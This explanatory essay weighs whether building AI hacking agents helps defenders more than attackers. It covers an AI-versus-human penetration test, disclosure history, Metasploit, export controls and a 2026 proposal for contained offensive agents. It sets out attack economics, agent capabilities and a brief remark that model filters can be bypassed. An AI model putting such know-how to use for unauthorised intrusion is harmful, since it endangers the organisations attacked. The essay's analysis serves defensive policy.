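# Offensive AI research as preparation for AI-guided cyberattacks

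## The argument, the objections and how to weigh them

Offensive AI research means building or testing AI systems that attack computers, for study or for authorised testing. The field took shape after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and university groups, security companies, AI developers and government institutes now work in it. Many of them argue that criminals and governments are going to use language models to break into systems, so defenders should learn beforehand what those attacks look like. Critics reply that the research can speed up the attacks it is meant to anticipate. Both sides accept that the work is dual use, meaning it can serve protective or harmful purposes. They disagree about timing and about whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

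### A penetration test, by a person and by an agent

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, describe one on the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in scope. Ten professionals took part. Each got a student-level account, a list of the parts of the network they could test, and a flat fee of $2,000 for roughly ten hours of work. They were not allowed to take destructive actions. They looked for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. They scored higher for producing an exploit, a working means of using a flaw, than for only confirming that the flaw existed. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, and the researchers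 held back publication until every flaw had a fix.

That last step resembles coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. It matters most for a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a fix.

Lin and colleagues also gave the job to agents. An agent is a language model that uses software tools in repeated steps to pursue a goal. An attack framework is the software around the model that gives it hacking tools, memory and the goal. The framework in this study, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to helper models, and a component that checks findings before submission. A researcher watched every run and could stop it at any time, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

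The model inside a framework can be swapped, and the choice can greatly affect the results. ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings in each of two runs, of which 55% were valid with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 82% with a mix of models from three companies. The mixed-model run took second place overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

Without the university's permission, either run would have been an AI-guided attack, which is an intrusion in which a language model chooses or carries out some of the steps.

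### The four premises

Spelled out, the case for doing such research as preparation needs four premises:

1. Attackers will use language models whether or not researchers study this.
2. Study shows defenders what they could not otherwise learn.
3. Defenders can act on it in time.
4. The work helps attackers less than it helps defenders.

Few researchers set out the argument at that length. A typical short version is on *Ethics*, a page in the documentation of hackingBuddyGPT, an open-source research framework for hacking with language models. Its developers write that attackers already use language models, so nobody can contain the threat any longer, and that "Blue Teams can only benefit from understanding the capabilities and limitations of LLMs" (blue teams defend networks). The page is undated, but nearly the same passage appears in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a paper on language models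 that try to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, so the reasoning goes back to the early days of the field.

In the passage, the developers assert that attackers already use the models. They give one example of what defenders could learn, which is how to tell a language model's attack patterns from a human's. On whether attackers gain less than defenders, they say that models people can run on their own machines were too weak for the task, and that the stronger cloud models were expensive and had filters, though they concede that people can get around the filters. They say almost nothing about timing. They released their prototypes and logs so that defensive researchers could prepare, and they assume that this preparation would come soon enough.

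Research meant to prepare for AI-guided attacks often has a second motive, which is to make security testing cheaper. Lin and colleagues rely heavily on this motive. They argue that human testers are too expensive to employ continuously and that the commercial AI alternatives are unavailable to many organisations, so they released ARTEMIS openly. Their main comparison is $18 an hour for the agent against $60 for a professional, but the $18 run, which used GPT-5, finished seventh. The run that finished second cost $59 an hour.

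The two motives are worth separating because they can justify different decisions about what to publish. Cheaper testing would be worthwhile even if no criminal ever used a language model, and it requires that the tool reach people who cannot afford a tester. Preparing for attackers requires only that the lessons reach defenders. A researcher who cites preparation but publishes the whole tool is usually relying on the case for cheaper testing to justify the release, which makes the tool just as cheap for attackers.

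### Where each premise is open to attack

The claim that attackers will use language models anyway is true in 2026. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, collects recent cases, including an intruder with little skill who in February used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls such attacks inevitable. But even if they are, research can help determine whether a technique reaches criminals next month or in three years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner worries that someone may develop techniques that suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. Building better attack frameworks comes close to searching for such techniques.

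The evidence is mixed on how much frameworks affect when AI-guided cyberattacks arrive. In the university test, the framework alone made a large difference: GPT-5 inside ARTEMIS beat half of the ten professionals, while the same model inside an older framework finished below all of them. But results also improve with new models, and academics who build frameworks have no control over when those are released. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a framework named cochise whose reported results improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025.

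The premise also involves a trade-off. As more attackers use language models, a new prototype adds less to their abilities, but it also gives defenders less advance knowledge of attacks, since they can study real intrusions instead.

The objection to the learning premise is that the lessons tend to be generic. A team might build a hacking agent and conclude that organisations should install updates promptly and require a second proof of identity at login, which was already known. The intruder GAO described in February used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices with weak passwords and no second check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in the same month, finds that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack. If attackers are using the same methods faster, most of the advice for defenders will stay the same.

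Some lessons, however, are specific to machines. Lin and colleagues saw ARTEMIS immediately send a helper after each promising lead, with up to eight working in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. The agent also reported more false findings and struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface. Designers of intrusion alarms could plausibly use these facts. So this premise probably holds for some papers and fails for others, depending on whether they contain anything defenders did not already know.

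The argument looks weakest on how quickly ordinary companies respond. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) distinguish firms with well-staffed security teams from "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, understaff security and are slow to apply fixes. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Such firms tend to spend on security after a successful attack, not after a warning. Murphy and Stone think this neglect was close to rational while skilled human attackers were scarce, because most small targets were not worth the labour. That scarcity no longer protects small firms once cheap AI agents can do the work.

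Defenders who want to use AI themselves face a further delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers can tolerate failures. Coordinated disclosure, the usual way to give defenders time, also works poorly here because it assumes a specific flaw and a specific vendor to notify. A general hacking agent has neither, and Happe and colleagues consider responsible disclosure practically infeasible for it.

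Happe and colleagues judge that the net short-term effect of AI agents in offensive security favours attackers, though cheap testing may benefit defenders in the long run. They particularly criticise the reassurance that a prototype is too weak to be dangerous. Many prototypes were weak when they were published, but anyone can put a newer model into a released framework, and the original author can't prevent it. The remark about weak local models is also becoming outdated, as Happe and colleagues point to recent research in which small models achieve competitive results. Many of those are open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. GAO describes a more directly worrying case from June 2026, in which an attacker used AI agents to find new attack techniques in security research and try them out in test environments.

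Lin and colleagues answer that their release added very little risk, given what others had already published and how easily people can build such tools. That may well be true of ARTEMIS, but later teams can make the same argument, and many small additions could add up to a substantial risk.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a better reply. It studied contests in which AI agents attacked rival machines while defending their own. When a defence counted only if it also kept the service running, the study found no statistically significant difference between the agents' success rates at defence and at initial break-in. This is some evidence that attackers won't necessarily have the advantage, but it doesn't show that the two rates are equal, and a firm that lags in security has no AI agent defending it.

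*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) offers two useful tests for weighing a given publication of AI research: whether attackers would have found the knowledge independently, and whether adequate defensive measures exist. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the maker can issue a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, where there may be no patch for a model's ability to hack.

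### The exposure window

Most of these disputes come down to two dates, and it helps to write them out. The exposure window is the time between attackers gaining a capability and defenders being ready for it:

exposure window = date defenders are ready − date attackers are able

If research brings defenders' readiness forward by *d* months and attackers' ability forward by *a* months, the window changes by *a* − *d* months. It narrows only when *d* is larger than *a*, so evidence that one side learned something is not enough to show whether the window narrowed or widened.

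In an invented example, if nobody did any research, attackers would be able to use some technique in month 12 and defenders would be ready for it in month 18. Open publication means releasing the paper, the framework and the logs to everyone. Contained research means keeping the agent inside a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, and passing the lessons to defenders, perhaps also releasing the tool to selected users.

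| Invented scenario | Attackers able | Defenders ready | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Open publication | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months |
| Contained research | Month 11 | Month 14 | 3 months |

Defenders gain four months whether the research is published openly or contained. Open publication still leaves them worse off than no research at all, because attackers gain six months. Contained research speeds attackers up by only one month. The example favors containment because it assumes that the lessons reach defenders as well as they would through open publication. If the lessons never reached them, defenders would not be ready until month 18, attackers would still be ready in month 11, and the window would grow to seven months.

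Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between people foreseeing a capability and that capability becoming widely available, which is when the exposure window opens. Better forecasting and delaying wide access both lengthen the buffer. If defenders start work as soon as they have the forecast, the exposure window is the time they still need when the buffer ends. Happe and colleagues similarly find grounds for discussing limits on access until defenders are better prepared.

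In real cases, nobody can observe the outcome in the "no research" row. An observer can find out whether an intruder used a published tool, how long after its release the intruder used it, and whether any defender changed something because of the research, but can only estimate when the same attack would have happened without the research.

The measure also doesn't account for severity. Eight months of petty break-ins might do less harm than three months of attacks on hospitals, so a shorter window is an improvement only if the attacks within it are no worse.

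The argument also assumes that attackers and defenders each become ready on a single date. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, drew the "window of exposure" for a software flaw as an area, with the number of people able to exploit the flaw on one axis and time on the other. An automatic attack tool quickly raises that number, and a patch shrinks the area only as people install it, which some never do. A large technology company might be ready for AI-guided attacks months before they arrive, while a small manufacturer with ten-year-old software may never be. If research brings the attacks forward by a month, that manufacturer is exposed for an extra month.

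## The precedent: publishing software flaws and hacking tools before language models

Schneier's drawing is part of an older dispute about what people should do when they find a flaw in someone else's software. Full disclosure, the main alternative to coordinated disclosure, means publishing the details immediately, often with a working exploit. According to Happe and colleagues, practitioners argued for full disclosure, while software vendors and computer emergency response teams (CERTs, which handle reports of flaws and incidents) preferred coordinated disclosure.

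Supporters of full disclosure argue mainly that it pressures vendors to fix flaws. If only the vendor knows about a flaw, it can put off fixing it, and its customers can't tell that they are exposed. H.D. Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, recalled on The Decibel Podcast that spreading exploits widely was "the only way that the vendor's gonna take software security seriously".

Moore put this into practice by publishing browser bugs throughout July 2006, and described the vendors' responses in *Q&A* (Greenemeier, 2006). Mozilla responded quickly to every issue, and Opera fixed each one in its weekly builds. Apple never replied, though it patched the most serious Safari flaw in September. Microsoft replied at first, then stopped, and updated Moore on more than 90 other pending issues only after a working exploit for one of its flaws became public.

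Moore also argued that defenders need exploits too. Without them, administrators have to trust that a patch worked, and developers of intrusion alarms can't write reliable detection rules.

The case for coordination is that attackers read the same publications, and most customers can do little until a patch exists. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research that found attacks on a flaw can grow by several orders of magnitude once it is public.

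### What disclosure did to patching and attacks

Moore was right that publicity pushes vendors to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure raised the probability of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, which suggests that a respected coordinator can also put pressure on them.

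Attackers also moved faster after full disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had only limited disclosure. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. The total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the life of the flaw. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once and security staff were presumably stretched.

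Coordination does not prevent attacks either. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unpublished flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. A likely reason is that attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. The advantage of coordination is that customers have a patch to install when the attacks come.

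Organisations did not install patches faster when exploit code came out before the patch, according to Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). The report used records from nearly 500 organisations to compare these flaws with flaws whose exploit code came out after the patch. With early exploit code, attacks ran an average of 98 days ahead, and organisations took an average of 63 days to fix the flaws, against 53 for the others. Detection rules also arrived later, which counts against Moore's argument about intrusion alarms, at least for exploits published before a patch.

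The 98-day figure should be read with caution. Kenna Security sells vulnerability management software, although a separate research firm, the Cyentia Institute, did the analysis. The gap also widens the longer the observation period, and the previous volume in the series put it at 47 days. More importantly, exploit writers may work fastest on the flaws attackers would have wanted anyway, in which case early publication didn't cause the whole difference.

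The studies are reasonably consistent. Publicity leads vendors to release patches sooner and attackers to act sooner, but there is little sign that early exploit code leads customers to install patches sooner. Any reduction in the exposure window therefore comes from the vendor's faster patch, and coordinated disclosure can achieve much of that reduction while helping attackers less.

### Metasploit

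Metasploit took the dispute beyond individual flaws. In 2003 Moore worked on the penetration testing team of a small consulting firm. The team depended on open-source and semi-underground tools, and most public exploit code was too badly documented to adapt for professional work. According to *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010), the firm had no time to build something better, so Moore built Metasploit after hours, at first as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were weapons.

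Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. The framework separates the exploit, which triggers a flaw, from the payload, the code that runs afterwards, so users can combine them. Most people who responded thought the framework was a terrible idea or badly made. After version 2.0, critics instead called it a "script kiddie tool", meaning a tool for unskilled people who run other people's code.

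By October 2006, Metasploit had 156 exploits. Moore told Greenemeier that the developers had first wanted only people who knew what they were doing to use it. But 90% of users ran the Windows version, although the program was written for Unix, and the team was building a graphical interface, partly to reduce support e-mails.

The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in October 2009. In an interview with Rapid7 (2019), Moore said the project had about 33,000 users at that point and 200,000 to 300,000 monthly downloaders a year or two later. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the growth was clearly large. Metasploit became a standard tool for penetration testers. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks, calls it "the universal language" for thinking about exploits in the company's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*.

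Metasploit had no common rule on disclosure, so each author decided when to release an exploit. Moore usually waited for a patch but made exceptions for slow vendors. According to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, the framework included exploit code for a Java zero-day before Oracle had patched the flaw, which affected millions of browser users.

Attackers use Metasploit too. In 2020 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* attributes 1,122 of them, roughly a tenth, to Metasploit and 1,441 to Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for authorised testing. Some of these servers may have belonged to authorised testers, who run the same software. The Cobalt Strike count also leaves out attackers who changed the software's settings, according to Recorded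 Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020*. In 2025 Cobalt Strike still made up about half of all detections of offensive tools, and Metasploit held its position, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*.

Cobalt Strike's lead suggests that keeping a tool off the open internet doesn't keep it from criminals. Fussell notes that cracked copies have always followed genuine releases.

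It remains unclear whether Metasploit did more good than harm. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) summarises the debate over free offensive tools. Critics say the tools arm attackers who would otherwise have had to pay for development. Supporters say they educate defenders, equip testers and bring newcomers into a short-staffed profession. Litvak found very little evidence for either view. Litvak's employer, the security company Intezer, found that references to open-source offensive tools had risen steadily in thousands of threat reports since 2015. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* attributes this to unskilled attackers using tools they could not build, and to advanced attackers, including government-backed groups, saving their effort for other things. The advanced attackers could have managed without the tools, so publication probably matters most for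 the unskilled ones.

Opinion also varied by profession. In *Portrait*, a Linux.com profile, Moore said that many system administrators would consider Moore more useful to attackers than to defenders, and that nearly all penetration testers would say the opposite. Moore believed that open tools always benefit defenders "in the long term", but this does not specify how long systems would stay exposed before then.

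### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments tried to restrict trade in such tools, but the attempt went badly at first. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2017) that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Exporters need a government licence for controlled goods, and each member writes its own binding rules. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods.

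The definition of intrusion software covered software that evades monitoring or defeats protections, and either extracts data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. The control applied to products that operate or communicate with intrusion software and to technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. The aim was to restrict the surveillance kits that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies.

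Defenders often use the same exploits and techniques as attackers. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign vendor may send a working exploit, and some protective products hook into a system and modify its code much as an intruder's would. In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar export controls and said that licences would be needed for commercial penetration testing products, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national. Security companies, independent researchers and civil-liberties groups objected, and the department withdrew the proposal. Katie Moussouris, a technical expert in the later talks, argued in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that under the original wording, licensing paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

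The United States failed to get the text changed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The members narrowed the software control to products specially designed for command and control of intrusion software. They exempted authorised software updates, as well as technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Hinck thought it was still unclear how the text treated legitimate security tools outside disclosure and incident response. The United States adopted its own rule in October 2021, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, and the rule took effect in March 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*).

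The control had some effect on its intended targets. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a leading seller of zero-day exploits, responded by limiting sales to approved government agencies in approved countries. But Hinck also mentions continuing revelations that European companies were selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern dictators. A definition based on what code does could not separate those sellers from researchers, and the members eventually wrote exemptions based on what people do with the code.

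### When publishing helps defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* explains more fully why publishing software flaws worked tolerably well. Besides whether attackers would discover a flaw independently and whether a defence exists, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether defenders would have learned of the flaw anyway, whether each side can understand and apply the knowledge, how many extra people will work on a solution, and how hard the solution is to distribute.

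Software flaws fit this list well. Attackers often find them independently, and vendors can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, then deliver it through automatic updates. Mechanical locks fit the list poorly, as a 2003 case illustrates. A researcher from computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

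Publication mostly helps attackers of middling skill, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", because the most skilled can discover the knowledge themselves and the least skilled can't use it. Ready-made code also helps people with little skill, as Metasploit's critics had complained.

They also reject the common defence that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This objection applies directly to Lin and colleagues' defence of releasing ARTEMIS.

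Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and nobody can patch people's trust in a familiar voice. This reason applies only partly to hacking agents, because they mostly attack digital systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider easiest to patch.

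### From a list of exploits to a general ability

The analogy fails most clearly on timing. Someone who finds a software flaw can wait for a patch before publishing it, but no single patch would stop a hacking agent, which has no fixed list of exploits and can look for another route if one is closed. Metasploit contained 156 exploits in 2006, and a diligent organisation could in principle have checked its systems against every one. Happe and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that Metasploit opened exploits to more users, but its modules were a curated set and a person chose the target.

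A published tool also gives defenders fixed code to recognise. Litvak wrote detection rules based on the code of open-source attack libraries, and the rules flagged malware that had borrowed from those libraries. An agent that writes new code for each target would leave less for such rules to match, though defenders may still detect it by its behaviour.

Fussell worries about a different loss, the time defenders had before less experienced attackers could use a published technique. Such attackers used to have to set up a lab and work through failures, but models now learn from public write-ups and can help them apply the technique. Fussell long thought that sharing tools among professionals usually did more good than harm, but doubts that this will last, and expects the most advanced work to move into vetted private groups. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. If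 it is right, though, ordinary disclosure is also affected, because leaving exploit code out of a flaw's description would no longer delay attackers for long.

Even for software, publishing flaws did not always lead to quick fixes. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that organisations fixed half of the vulnerabilities in their Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP. Such long delays are more dangerous when an AI agent can try old flaws on many targets with little effort.

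Part of the precedent still applies, because many of the agent's ways in depend on particular software flaws, which vendors can patch if they find them first. Mosk studied large US companies that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. These companies more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without access, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change. This supports giving vendors the ability before others have it, which is closer to coordinated disclosure than to publishing a toolkit. Mosk could observe when vendors issued fixes, but not whether their customers installed them.

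## The 2026 proposal to teach AI agents to hack

The kind of early access Mosk studied depends on an AI company happening to build a model that hacks well. In February 2026, Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues proposed that researchers build such systems deliberately. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* is a position paper rather than an experimental study, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists it among its papers. It is the fullest statement of the case for offensive AI research as preparation. Zhuo and colleagues want researchers to develop very capable hacking agents, keep them in locked environments, and share what the agents find with defenders.

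### Why an attack that mostly fails can pay

The argument starts from labour costs, and from the same shortage of skilled attackers that Murphy and Stone describe. A criminal group could spend weeks breaking into one bank, or send the same crude attack to millions of people, but it could not afford to work out a separate attack for each small target. An agent can do that, and it needs to succeed only rarely to make money:

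expected profit per target = chance of success × value of a success − cost of an attempt

A hypothetical attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and brings in $1,000 when it does, so the average target yields $1. If each attempt takes $50 of a person's time, the attacker loses $49 per target. If an agent with the same success rate makes each attempt for $0.50, the attacker earns $0.50 per target, or $500,000 from a million targets. The break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success, so it falls from 5% to 0.05%.

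A hundredfold fall in cost is plausible. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for sensitive information. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was more precise than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, at a hundredth of the price. The task simulated what a blackmailer might do after a break-in, so it doesn't measure the cost of breaking in.

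Carlini and colleagues use a slightly different formula, in which the attacker pays once to find a flaw and build an exploit, then earns something from each victim. This formula explains why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If agents make exploits cheap to develop, obscure programs become worth attacking too.

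Both formulas leave out some of the attacker's costs. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, point out that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of dull work such as administration, managing customers and turning stolen goods into cash. This work reduces what a successful attack is worth. Failed attempts can also set off alarms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds current attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect but warns that later ones may be stealthier, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The formulas also don't cover spies who want one particular ministry's files, because they describe criminals who want money from anyone.

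Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI-driven attacks are inevitable because developers' safeguards will not stop determined attackers, who can use other models, bypass the protections or develop the capability themselves. In its strongest form, the inevitability premise requires only that attempts are cheap and that at least one capable model is beyond its developer's control, even if criminals are not brilliant and no particular company is careless.

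### Benchmarks, trained agents and containment

Zhuo and colleagues first propose better benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring agents. Existing benchmarks omitted important stages of real attacks, such as combining several exploits, and none tested whether a defensive agent could find flaws across a whole software project. They want realistic simulated systems that cover an attack from start to finish, with regular updates as attackers change their methods. They also want checks on the test environments themselves, because an agent may pass a badly built test without solving the task.

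The paper's table of best scores is now out of date. It lists 55% on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, 28.9% on CyberGym, in which an agent has to trigger a flaw somewhere in a large project, and 12.5% on CVE-Bench, which uses real vulnerabilities. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. Mosk adds that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. These tests differ from those in the table, so the scores are not directly comparable. But benchmarks hardly covered long attacks at the time of the table, and two months later a model could carry one out, at least on a network with no active defenders.

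The second proposal is to train agents for offence. Most hacking agents in early 2026 were general models that followed a procedure written by experts. Zhuo and colleagues thought that such agents could solve competition puzzles and find minor flaws, but that finding zero-days at scale would require models trained to attack. They pointed to coding agents, which had already moved from fixed procedures to learned behaviour.

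This proposal has held up less well than the rest. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. The model could find them because it was better at reasoning about code and more autonomous. If general progress produces strong hacking agents anyway, the inevitability premise becomes more convincing, but a special training programme becomes less useful.

The third proposal is governance, which is meant to make the other two safe. Each version of an agent would take standard tests, and the results would put it in a release tier that determines where and how people may run it. The obvious weakness is that the tiers depend on benchmarks the paper describes as incomplete. A score also depends on both the model and the framework, as GPT-5's results in Lin and colleagues' test showed, so a model's tier could be wrong as soon as someone writes a better framework.

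The offensive agents would stay in audited cyber ranges, which would be faithful copies of real systems, isolated from the public internet. Each agent's tools would be strictly limited, and a tamper-evident log would record its every action.

Inside the range, an agent would find a flaw and prove that it was real. Developers would use the record of this work to produce a suggested patch and an automatic test to check that the flaw had not returned. They would also use the attack agents to train or supervise separate defence-only agents, which could detect flaws, explain their causes and repair them, and which would be the only agents to leave the range.

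This is a more specific version of contained research, and it addresses a real problem, since a small company needs repairs much more than it needs an expert attacker. But the label "defence-only" is too strong, because an agent that finds and explains flaws in other people's code has already done part of an attacker's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites software vulnerability detection as an example of a defensive tool that may also help malicious users. The label would be more accurate for an agent that worked only on its owner's code, or one that only installed and tested fixes.

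### What later events settled

Zhuo and colleagues respond to three views that, if correct, would make their programme impractical or less urgent. One is that expert hacking agents are very hard to build. They largely agree, noting that good records of complex attacks are scarce, that agents were poor at using specialist tools, and that new attacks may look unlike anything a model has seen. But they hope that closer work between AI and security researchers will overcome these problems.

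There was already some evidence against this view. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where people report security flaws for rewards. Mythos Preview then settled the matter for most purposes. It did not solve the problem of restricting an expert hacking agent to responsible researchers, which Zhuo and colleagues say would be even harder than building one.

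Another view is that attackers will adopt agents slowly, because criminals need tools that are reliable and hard to detect. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits and earlier exploit tools were also unreliable at first and still made money. They add that automating only part of human attackers' work may be enough to change the economics of attacks.

In March 2026, the sceptics had the better evidence. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels and found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption of the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled people used AI much as other programmers did, to check errors and look things up, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful. AI developers' safeguards also seemed to be having some effect. The study covered the ordinary criminal underground but not governments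 or serious organised crime.

By November this picture was out of date. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Zhuo and colleagues were right that attackers would adopt AI agents, which took well under a year.

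Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the rise in speed and scale and the fall in costs largely to cheap, capable models combined with widely available attack frameworks. Those frameworks were originally designed for authorised testing, which complicates the case for the proposal. Hughes and colleagues similarly observe that new hacking techniques come mostly from academics, security companies and governments, and are then adapted by criminals, who have neither the money nor the skills for research.

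The claim that "attackers will do it anyway" is partly a prediction about what defenders will publish. Well-funded government hackers may well develop strong agents on their own. Ordinary criminals seem to have waited for others to build the tools, so when they got them depended on the security profession's choices. This is an argument against open release more than against contained research, and Zhuo and colleagues also oppose open release of the strongest agents.

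The last view is that AI progress may stall because of cost, regulation or diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues answer that existing models already strained defences, and that planning around a slowdown would be reckless. Progress did not stall in 2026. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* refers to the "unrelenting progress" of the leading models. Progress could still slow, but attackers would keep the models they already have.

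### Whether attack agents are the best defence

This evidence supports the claim that attacks are becoming cheaper and more common, so organisations need better defences, but it doesn't show that better attack agents are the best defence. The paper argues mainly against relying on safeguards built into models, and organisations have other options, most of which predate language models.

The profit formula also shows what a defender can change. In the invented example, an attempt costs $0.50 and one in 1,000 succeeds. If ordinary precautions halve the success rate, the profit disappears. If attempts then become ten times cheaper, the attack is profitable again, and the success rate has to fall to one in 20,000 to remove the profit. Basic security can therefore make a large difference without any AI, but it has to keep improving as attempts get cheaper.

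Attack agents can help most with patching, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, when Mozilla was using Mythos Preview, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. A browser maker can deliver those fixes to most users automatically.

Other projects have trouble keeping up. Happe and colleagues give the example of cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers stopped paying for reported flaws in early 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. The share of valid reports had fallen from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025. The reports later became much better, and the maintainers spent several hours a day on the good ones. Better tools for finding flaws can therefore add to a small team's backlog.

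Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. A burst of discoveries could temporarily make things worse for the many firms that are slow to install updates, since each published patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw that these firms have not fixed.

Reducing internet exposure avoids part of this race. If an old server cannot be reached from the internet, an outsider cannot attack it directly, even if it has undiscovered flaws. Taking it offline is often cheap and requires no knowledge of what the attacker's agent can do. This approach has practical limits, since a shop needs a website, employees need remote access, and an intruder with a stolen password may come in through a service that has to stay open. An agent could help by looking for forgotten machines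 and keys, but this is much easier than discovering zero-days, and existing tools can do much of it.

Safer design removes weaknesses before anyone has to patch them. Happe and colleagues recommend deleting code that nobody maintains. The Linux kernel's developers did this in April 2026, when they removed about 138,000 lines, including old network drivers. Attackers can't exploit deleted code, however good their agents are. But redesign is slow and does little for machines already in use, including the ten-year-old systems that cheap attacks are most likely to reach.

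The known measures look like the better investment against the attacks seen so far. According to Martin, the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses being exploited are new and that established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

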